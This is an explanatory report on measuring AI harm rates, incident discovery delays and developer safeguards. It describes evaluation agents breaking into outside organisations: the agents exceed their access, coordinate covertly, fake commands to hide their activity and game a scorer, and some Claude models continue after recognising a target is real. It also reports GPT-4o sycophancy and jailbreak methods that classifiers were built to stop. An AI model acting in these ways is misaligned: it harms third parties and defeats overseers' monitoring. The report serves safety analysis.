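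Trout and colleagues compared three pairs of series, each with one incident series and one usage series, which avoids the averaging. One pair covers a single year, so the last column converts each result to a yearly rate.

| Incidents | Use | Growth in each | Ratio at the end | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, 2023–2025 | Business API spending | about 2× and 25× | 8.7% | −71% |
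| Lawsuits, 2023–2025 | Business API spending | about 3× and 25× | 12.1% | −65% |
| Incident index, 2023–2025 | Usage index | 3.77× and 19.26× | 19.6% | −56% |
| OpenAI's moderation series, 2024–2025 | ChatGPT messages | 5.1× and 5.8× | 87.5% | −12.5% |

How much the ratio of incidents to use falls depends heavily on the choice of series. The top row divides a count that includes many scams and political fakes by business spending on access to models. But when a company triples its spending on a coding tool, it doesn't increase the number of people who might see a deepfake advertisement. In the bottom row, the figures for incidents and use at least come from the same company, and the ratio hardly changes.

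OpenAI's moderation figures are also an imperfect count of harm. They include material the company caught before it hurt anyone, and they rise when it spends more on detection. They also change with company policy. In 2024 OpenAI removed a feature that let people find shared conversations, and taking down the links accounted for more than 80% of the actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded those removals. If they had included them, moderation would have appeared to grow much more slowly, and the ratio would have fallen further.

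Trout and colleagues argue that the true decline is larger than the one they report, because prevented harms and duplicate notices inflate the incident index. This follows only if those entries grew faster than the rest of the index, which may have happened as companies expanded their detection. If they stayed a constant share of the index, they would not affect the trend, because every series is scaled to start from 1.

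They also suspect that the AI Incident Database misses more and more incidents as AI failures become too ordinary for the news, which would instead make the rate look lower than it is. If the true rate had stayed level, the share of incidents that get recorded would have had to fall by about four-fifths in two years. A drop that large is hard to believe for deaths that lead to lawsuits, but more plausible for failures a company has good reason to keep quiet, such as its internal assistant deleting the wrong file.

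Even a real fall in the average incident rate could hide a growing danger in one part of the market. Suppose AI search summaries cause 1 incident per million uses and agents cause 10 per million tasks. In the first year, people use each 10 million times, and there are 110 incidents, or 5.5 per million uses. In the second year, there are 190 million summaries and 20 million agent tasks, and agents now cause 15 incidents per million tasks. Total incidents rise to 490, but the overall rate falls to 2.3 per million. These figures are invented, but Trout and colleagues acknowledge that consumer measures dominate their usage index and that Google's token count is inflated because Google runs AI on every search.

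They draw only a modest conclusion, because three yearly figures cannot establish a statistical trend and the ratio leaves out how bad each incident is. Elsewhere in their report, they argue that the worst cases have become more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. There is good evidence that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but it does not establish how much safer each use has become.

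### Chatbots and self-harm

A narrower question makes it easier to match harm closely to exposure. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations there are in which an American user seeks support and a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. Nobody publishes that number, so they estimated it in three steps.

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were American, and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gives 34 million American users of all chatbots in an average week of January 2024, and 243 million by December 2025.
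2. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to every chatbot in every week of both years.
3. From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they estimated that 60% of responses in such conversations were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.

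| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3× |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7× |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56× |

The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues print the last division upside down, as "3/1.7 = 0.55" instead of 1.7/3, but their conclusion that the rate fell is correct.

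The 0.15% is a weak point because it may not hold for other chatbots. An app that offers artificial companions may attract more people in distress than ChatGPT does, and a chatbot for office work may attract fewer. If the percentage is wrong by the same factor for all chatbots, the error cancels out of the rate, because it changes the number of conversations and the number of bad responses in the same proportion. The error affects the rate only if other chatbots differ from ChatGPT and their share of use changes.

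Changing the assumed share of distressed users on other chatbots alters the estimated totals a good deal but barely alters the estimated growth. As a rough test, suppose ChatGPT had 75% of use in 2024 and 65% in 2025, and distressed users were twice as common on the other chatbots. Relevant conversations would then have risen from 5 million in 2024 to about 16 million in 2025, a 3.2-fold increase rather than a threefold one. If distressed users were half as common elsewhere, the increase would be 2.8-fold.

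The assumption that other companies' models improved along with OpenAI's has a bigger effect. If the other chatbots had kept giving bad responses 60% of the time throughout 2025, the overall rate would have been about 43%. If distressed users were also twice as common on those chatbots, the rate would have been about 47%, and bad responses would have grown from 3 million to 7.6 million. The rate falls in every version, but the entire fall is based on OpenAI's tests of its own products.

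Those tests used conversations that OpenAI called "challenging", so the 60% rate of bad responses is probably too high for ordinary conversations, and the totals of 2.4 and 4 million may be too high as well. On the other hand, the 0.15% leaves out people who seek help with self-harm without any explicit sign of planning or intent. A bad response also doesn't necessarily lead to an injury. The estimate treats adults and teenagers alike, although most of the prominent deaths involved teenagers, who are heavy users of apps with artificial characters designed to agree with them.

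On the study's assumptions, American users received about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 and roughly 65,000 a week in January 2025. By December 2025 the figure had fallen to about 29,000, although there were seven times as many users as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues concede that comparing two whole years makes this rise and fall look like a steady change. By the end of 2025, bad responses may have been falling in number as well as in rate.

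To express their uncertainty, they let each harm estimate vary by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then repeatedly drew random values within those ranges and checked the direction of the trends. They assign 58.6% to "mitigating" (exposure rises and the rate falls), 9.8% to "escalating" (both rise) and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

The 58.6% understates how often the simulation shows a falling rate. With the same margins, the rate falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws. Mengesha and colleagues then move some of that 82% to "unclassifiable", because the direction is not the same in every draw. They also draw harm and exposure independently, although they calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a percentage, so an error in the number of users would affect both figures without changing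 the rate. Their margins do less to capture the chance that OpenAI's test results do not apply to other companies' chatbots or to real conversations.

### Security incidents have no denominator

The same method failed for cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out how many large financial firms suffer a data breach after attackers use AI against them. They used a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon, which pools cases from investigators, insurers and law enforcement. The report recorded 12,195 confirmed breaches of all kinds in the year to October 2024, and more than 22,000 in the year to October 2025. In finance and insurance, the number rose by 40%, from 927 to 1,300.

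For financial firms known to have at least 1,000 employees, however, the count fell from 117 to 50. Mengesha and colleagues think the drop is noise, because the organisations that give Verizon data change from year to year and the size of the firm is unknown in about 70% of the financial breaches. They also had no data on which breaches involved AI, so they assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now do.

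The exposure would be the number of attacks, including those that failed and those that nobody noticed. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and firms have little reason to report the ones they stopped. Nearly every case involving a large firm in Verizon's data is a confirmed breach (96% in the later year), which suggests that failed attacks seldom reach the investigators. Mengesha and colleagues called the question unclassifiable because they had no usable trend in either harm or exposure.

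It is also unclear whether fraud involving deepfakes has become more frequent. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints, with losses of $632 million, mentioned AI, but the FBI's report on that year was the first to have a section on AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. Victims also often cannot tell whether a video or a message came from a model.

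These numbers cover attacks that criminals carry out with AI. The totals do not separate attacks on AI products, such as one exploiting EchoLeak, from other breaches. The CVE catalogue is more relevant, but it lists flaws, including EchoLeak, whether or not anyone has exploited them. A surge in entries for AI products could mean worse software, more software or more researchers looking. Surveys that ask companies about breaches of their AI systems have a related weakness, because the share answering yes will rise as more companies install them, even if each system is no easier to attack.

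### What compulsory reporting adds

Far better figures exist for self-driving cars. The American road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was active within the previous 30 seconds. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them with property damage. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The classifier gives a 91% chance that exposure really rose while the rate fell.

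Crash reports are compulsory, but the national mileage is partly guesswork. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues took the mileage milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, scaled them up using two estimates of its share of all miles (49% and 68%), and averaged the results. Using either share alone puts the total between 137 and 234 million miles. The crash rate would be 7.5 per million miles at the low end of that range and 4.4 at the high end, both well below the 2024 rate.

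California's compulsory collision records can be used to check how well a database built on press reports tracks real events. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four self-driving car incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation to at most 0.20.

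Abraham and colleagues also used fixed rules to sort the months of each series into phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The state's data showed abrupt shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 that did not appear in the database.

This is a reason for caution about the insurance study, which uses the same database for one of its main series. The database does not track monthly changes in driverless car crashes, even though these attract more press attention than most AI failures. It might still show the correct direction over several years, which is all the incident index requires.

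Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by California's mileage. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was nearly flat, while incidents per million miles tended to fall. The decline was not statistically significant, since a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time if there were no real trend. The national comparison shows a clearer fall, but it covers a later period and its mileage is less certain.

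### What could explain the trends

Growth in use is enough to explain the rising totals for chatbots and cars, because in both cases exposure grew faster than harm. But none of these studies isolates the effect of building a model into a product, because none compares the same work done with and without one. In the self-harm estimate, the fall in the rate comes entirely from the newer OpenAI models, because only the percentage of bad responses changes. The rate for cars may have fallen because the software improved, or because the additional miles were on easier roads or with more careful operators.

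At least one consumer harm, deepfakes, has not become rarer relative to its exposure. Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents and adjusted the monthly counts for press attention and the availability of tools. The adjusted level rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months of their data. Their measure of availability is crude because it counts the stars (a kind of bookmark) that developers gave to eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are only loosely related to how many fakes people make. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the result for chatbots and self-harm applies to other consumer harms.

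There is no usable incident rate for agents, because the AI Incident Database has only a handful of cases, companies have reasons to keep internal failures quiet, and no public source counts the tasks that agents carry out. The experiments with tools suggest a higher risk per task than in chat, but they do not show how large that risk is in real products. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool incident data from their customers and to work with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI. Those records could supply the incident counts and the amount of use needed to calculate a rate for agents.

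## Who discovers serious incidents, and how long does it take?

Developers have described a few serious incidents in enough detail to date them. Four dates matter in each: when the incident happened, when the developer noticed it, when the developer told the affected party, and when the public learned. How quickly the developer notices an incident depends mostly on how closely it watches its models. The later delays depend on what the developer does after noticing.

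### A product update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users. It soon withdrew the update because the model flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before the release. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and expert testers talked to it. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to see how they reacted.

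The results on the test questions generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and decided to launch.

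The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause it, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win users' approval would tend to do well on it.

Users soon reported that the model praised virtually any idea uncritically and even supported outright delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI watched the early feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The faulty model had been live for roughly five days in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in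 GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI published that statement, its first explanation, on 29 April. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account of 2 May, which reminded him of a good post-mortem on a service outage. In the May account, OpenAI also admitted that it had not drawn attention to the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its account gives no figure for how sycophantic either version was, so outsiders cannot tell how large a change the tests missed.

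Anyone using the product can notice flattery because it appears in ordinary replies. When an agent breaks into another organisation's server, the only traces may be in logs, so someone may have to read them to discover the break-in.

### The breach that Hugging Face found first

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder broke into some production systems at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort real threats from routine security alerts, caught the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used.

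The company also had trouble investigating. It first tried using commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running them in ExploitGym, an internal evaluation of whether models can exploit security vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

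OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alert showed agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, in activity separate from the breach. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

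If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection. But Hugging Face might itself have traced the attack, because its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they could all reach Artifactory, an internal service from which they installed software. During training runs in May, some began leaving notes for one another there.

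- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made Artifactory crash, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

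Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. Its responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. The sensors had worked, but the staff who saw the alert judged it unimportant, so better sensors would not have solved the problem.

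OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

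The two reports give different motives for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

Both reports trace much of the behaviour to tasks that could not be completed. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also blames messages that drew other agents into the scheme, and the research model's persistence, which its training had encouraged. During training, the model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around its restrictions.

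The agents also tried to disguise their actions. METR found that they successfully faked some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different records, but the difference matters to anyone who relies on transcripts to find incidents afterwards.

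OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or the company's planned remedies. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that it drafted the report somewhat cautiously because it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. The report is therefore strongest on what the agents did, and readers must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of how its staff responded.

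METR has since asked for deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months. They would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It is restricting internet access from its research systems, isolating risky tests more strictly, and expanding the use of monitors that read models' written reasoning. Two other changes, a tool for quickly shutting down evaluations and a central process for responding to incidents, address the mistake of 27 June more directly.

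### Three break-ins in Anthropic's old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents.

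All three arose in evaluations run with an outside firm, Irregular. The models had to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target; reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but carried on |
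| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems; took a security company's credentials | Considered the possibility, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account three days later. At first it reached only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Automated security systems at PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package, removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on the 15 machines.

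Evidence of the earliest incident had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months before anyone searched for it, and finding it then took two days. Anthropic describes its review as proactive, and no victim had complained, but it says that closer monitoring of the evaluations or a more thorough reading of the transcripts would have helped expose the problem sooner.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because it had told the models that nothing they could reach was on the real internet. That explains much of what happened, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that it was in a real company's systems. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have.

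Only the newest model stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging, but the models faced different situations, so the comparison was not controlled. Anthropic promised to monitor evaluation transcripts continuously and check outside firms more strictly, and it was discussing an independent review with METR. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, also records a temporary halt in training.

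### Eight weeks to notice, four more to tell

A similar search at OpenAI found a break-in at an Australian government website. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got around restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

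OpenAI told reporters that the breach arose in an internal evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Some other press reports say only that the agent was doing research, which could suggest ordinary use inside the company. OpenAI said its models had been looking for answers to questions about Australia and had taken actions the company did not intend. It found no evidence that the models had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

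TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's notice to the government. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, until a review of old runs, prompted in part by the Hugging Face attack, uncovered it on 11 August. OpenAI notified the government 30 days later.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November fill in the rest. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence:

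- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally. Its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The message described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing, but it went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.
- Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, on the afternoon of 11 September, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.
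- The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI had sent the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). He complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI had a better route, because Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

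A month is a long time for an incident that OpenAI had already documented, even though a review of billions of runs may produce many leads that take time to check. Anthropic took three days to contact its three organisations. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations and is giving them technical support.

The government was also slow. Its systems missed the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why. The portal ran on an old system, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of such breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie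 zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

### Comparing the delays

| Incident and setting | Happened | Developer noticed | Developer told affected party | Public learned | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (customer product) | From 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 29 April, in a public statement | Users saw it within days; first explanation on 29 April | Some testers sensed a problem; users identified it |
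| Hugging Face (evaluation, with earlier signs in training) | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal (evaluation) | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 10 September | 23 September | OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's evaluations with Irregular) | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 27 July, reaching two of the three | 30 July | Anthropic, though PyPI had removed the package |

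OpenAI recognised the fault in its chat product after three days. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible nine days after the breach began and four days after it became public. The Medicare breach went undetected for almost eight weeks, and Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for about three months.

In the agent cases, no developer's monitoring caught the break-in at an outside organisation while it was happening. OpenAI and Anthropic found the Medicare breach and the three other break-ins only when they reread old records, after learning from the Hugging Face case what to look for. Hugging Face also helped by publishing before it knew who was responsible, which let OpenAI connect its own investigation to the breach.

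However, developers cannot count on victims to notice. Staff at Hugging Face, a technology company with automated monitoring, caught the intrusion within days, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The table also omits incidents that nobody has found yet, or that a company has found but not disclosed, so typical delays may well be longer than those shown.

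These cases are weak evidence of how often customer products fail. Three of the four arose in evaluations, where developers often remove safeguards and set unusually hard tasks. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. Both companies have an interest in separating their products from these failures, and METR did not check OpenAI's claim in its investigation.

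Unlike most incident reports, Anthropic's review includes a count of opportunities. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 4 in every 100,000. That rate applies to models without their usual safeguards, on tasks that told them to attack something. If many of the runs had no working route to the internet, the rate per real opportunity for harm would be higher.

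## How much do a developer's own safeguards prevent?

OpenAI and Anthropic put several layers of safeguards on their commercial products. The company decides who gets an account, the model may refuse a request, and classifiers may block the request or the reply. Software limits what the model can do with any tools it has, and reviewers can search the logs later. Much of the measured evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

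### Who gets access

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has looser ones, and organisations can apply for it through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Vetting users provides information that the text of a request can't. A penetration tester, whom a client pays to break into its systems, asks for the same help as a criminal. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Fable therefore blocks tasks such as writing exploits until the company has better ways to limit them to trustworthy users.

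Vetting does little to stop a dishonest employee of an approved organisation, or a thief with an employee's password. Developers also know little about their ordinary users. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users for almost three weeks.

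The main drawback is that legitimate specialists must apply and wait, or make do with the restricted model. A narrower product can partly avoid this problem. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos without joining the cybersecurity programme, but only inside a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the repairs.

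### What the model refuses by itself

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. This training doesn't require a second system to check each message, and it carries over to every product that uses the model. It works best on people who ask openly.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, found that refusal training did little against people who disguised their requests. The researchers ran a sample of prompts from a red-teaming exercise on versions of one Claude model. About 16% of the prompts succeeded on a version without refusal training, and about 14% on the version with it. Adding a classifier on the input cut the success rate to 2%, and adding a second one on the output cut it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model gave few useful answers, probably because the red-teamers had distorted their questions to get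 past the classifiers.

Those models are old, but the trade-off remains. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turns down more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports the opposite pattern when that model was tested as an agent without the safeguards that the company adds in its products. Of the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate and borderline security work and refused malicious requests least often. Such a model is more useful to security staff, but the other safeguards have to stop more malicious requests.

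A model can also handle harmful requests less carefully in products that leave out safety instructions. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled such requests better in its own chat service, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than when developers called the model with no system prompt.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

A safety classifier estimates how likely a request or reply is to be harmful, and the company chooses the score at which to block it. For Fable, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

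- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which both attackers and defenders do;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning systems that are open to the public;
- benign use, such as debugging.

The classifiers should block everything in the first two groups. They also block a large part of the third and occasionally some of the fourth, because Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low. It calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". The classifiers block harmless requests near the boundary so that they also catch harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that moves the boundary only a little will unlock requests that were probably harmless.

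Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly innocent people when harmful requests are rare. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is then

*s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. These figures are invented.

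| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Share of blocks that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin (*s* = 95%, *f* = 0.5%) | 950 | about 50,000 | 50 | 1.9% |
| Wide margin (*s* = 99%, *f* = 2%) | 990 | about 200,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Better classifier (*s* = 95%, *f* = 0.05%) | 950 | about 5,000 | 50 | 16% |

Even with the narrow margin, the classifier wrongly blocks one in 200 legitimate requests, which is more than 50 for each harmful request it blocks. Widening the margin blocks 40 more harmful requests a day, but also about 150,000 more harmless ones. That tradeoff may be sensible if each of the 40 could help someone attack a power grid, and unwise if they ask for information anyone could find with a search engine. A better classifier reduces false alarms without letting more harmful requests through, but it takes time to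 build.

The mistakes also affect some users more than others. Chemists and network administrators trigger the classifier constantly, while a novelist may never trigger it. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions.

Fable 5's safeguards had an unusually wide margin. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. Blocked users still get an answer from a less capable Claude model.

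Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks, although a classifier it added to Fable 5 in June 2026 temporarily caught more routine coding. Help Net Security reported that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says protection is as strong as before, but fewer blocks could also mean that the classifiers became more lenient. To check, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests each version misses.

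### Constitutional Classifiers, then and now

The best-documented classifiers are those Sharma and colleagues introduced in January 2025. The team started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and forbid. A model without safety training then wrote examples of both kinds, and software translated them, paraphrased them, and inserted them into known jailbreaks. The team trained two classifiers on these examples. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the reply as it was generated and could stop it partway through.

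The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make a protected model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). No jailbreak in their 113 reports produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. One had seemed to, but only because an error in the surrounding software kept sending text after the classifier had been triggered.

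That prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's chat service, far too much for a commercial product. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more than the model alone and used 23.7% more computing power. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreaks that differed from those in its training, against 14% for the model alone. But the paid red-teamers never attacked the improved version, so the best evidence that the safeguard withstands attack comes from the prototype, which refused too much to be deployed.

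*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to its earlier design. Further testing of that design had exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter fragments of a forbidden question through harmless text, or have the model reply in code words that made sense only when read with the question. The new classifier therefore evaluates the question and answer together.

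To save money, the production system first checks every exchange with a small detector that uses the model's own internal activity. The detector passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to determine whether to block. The table compares this version with three earlier designs. A "high-risk flaw" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

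| Design | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

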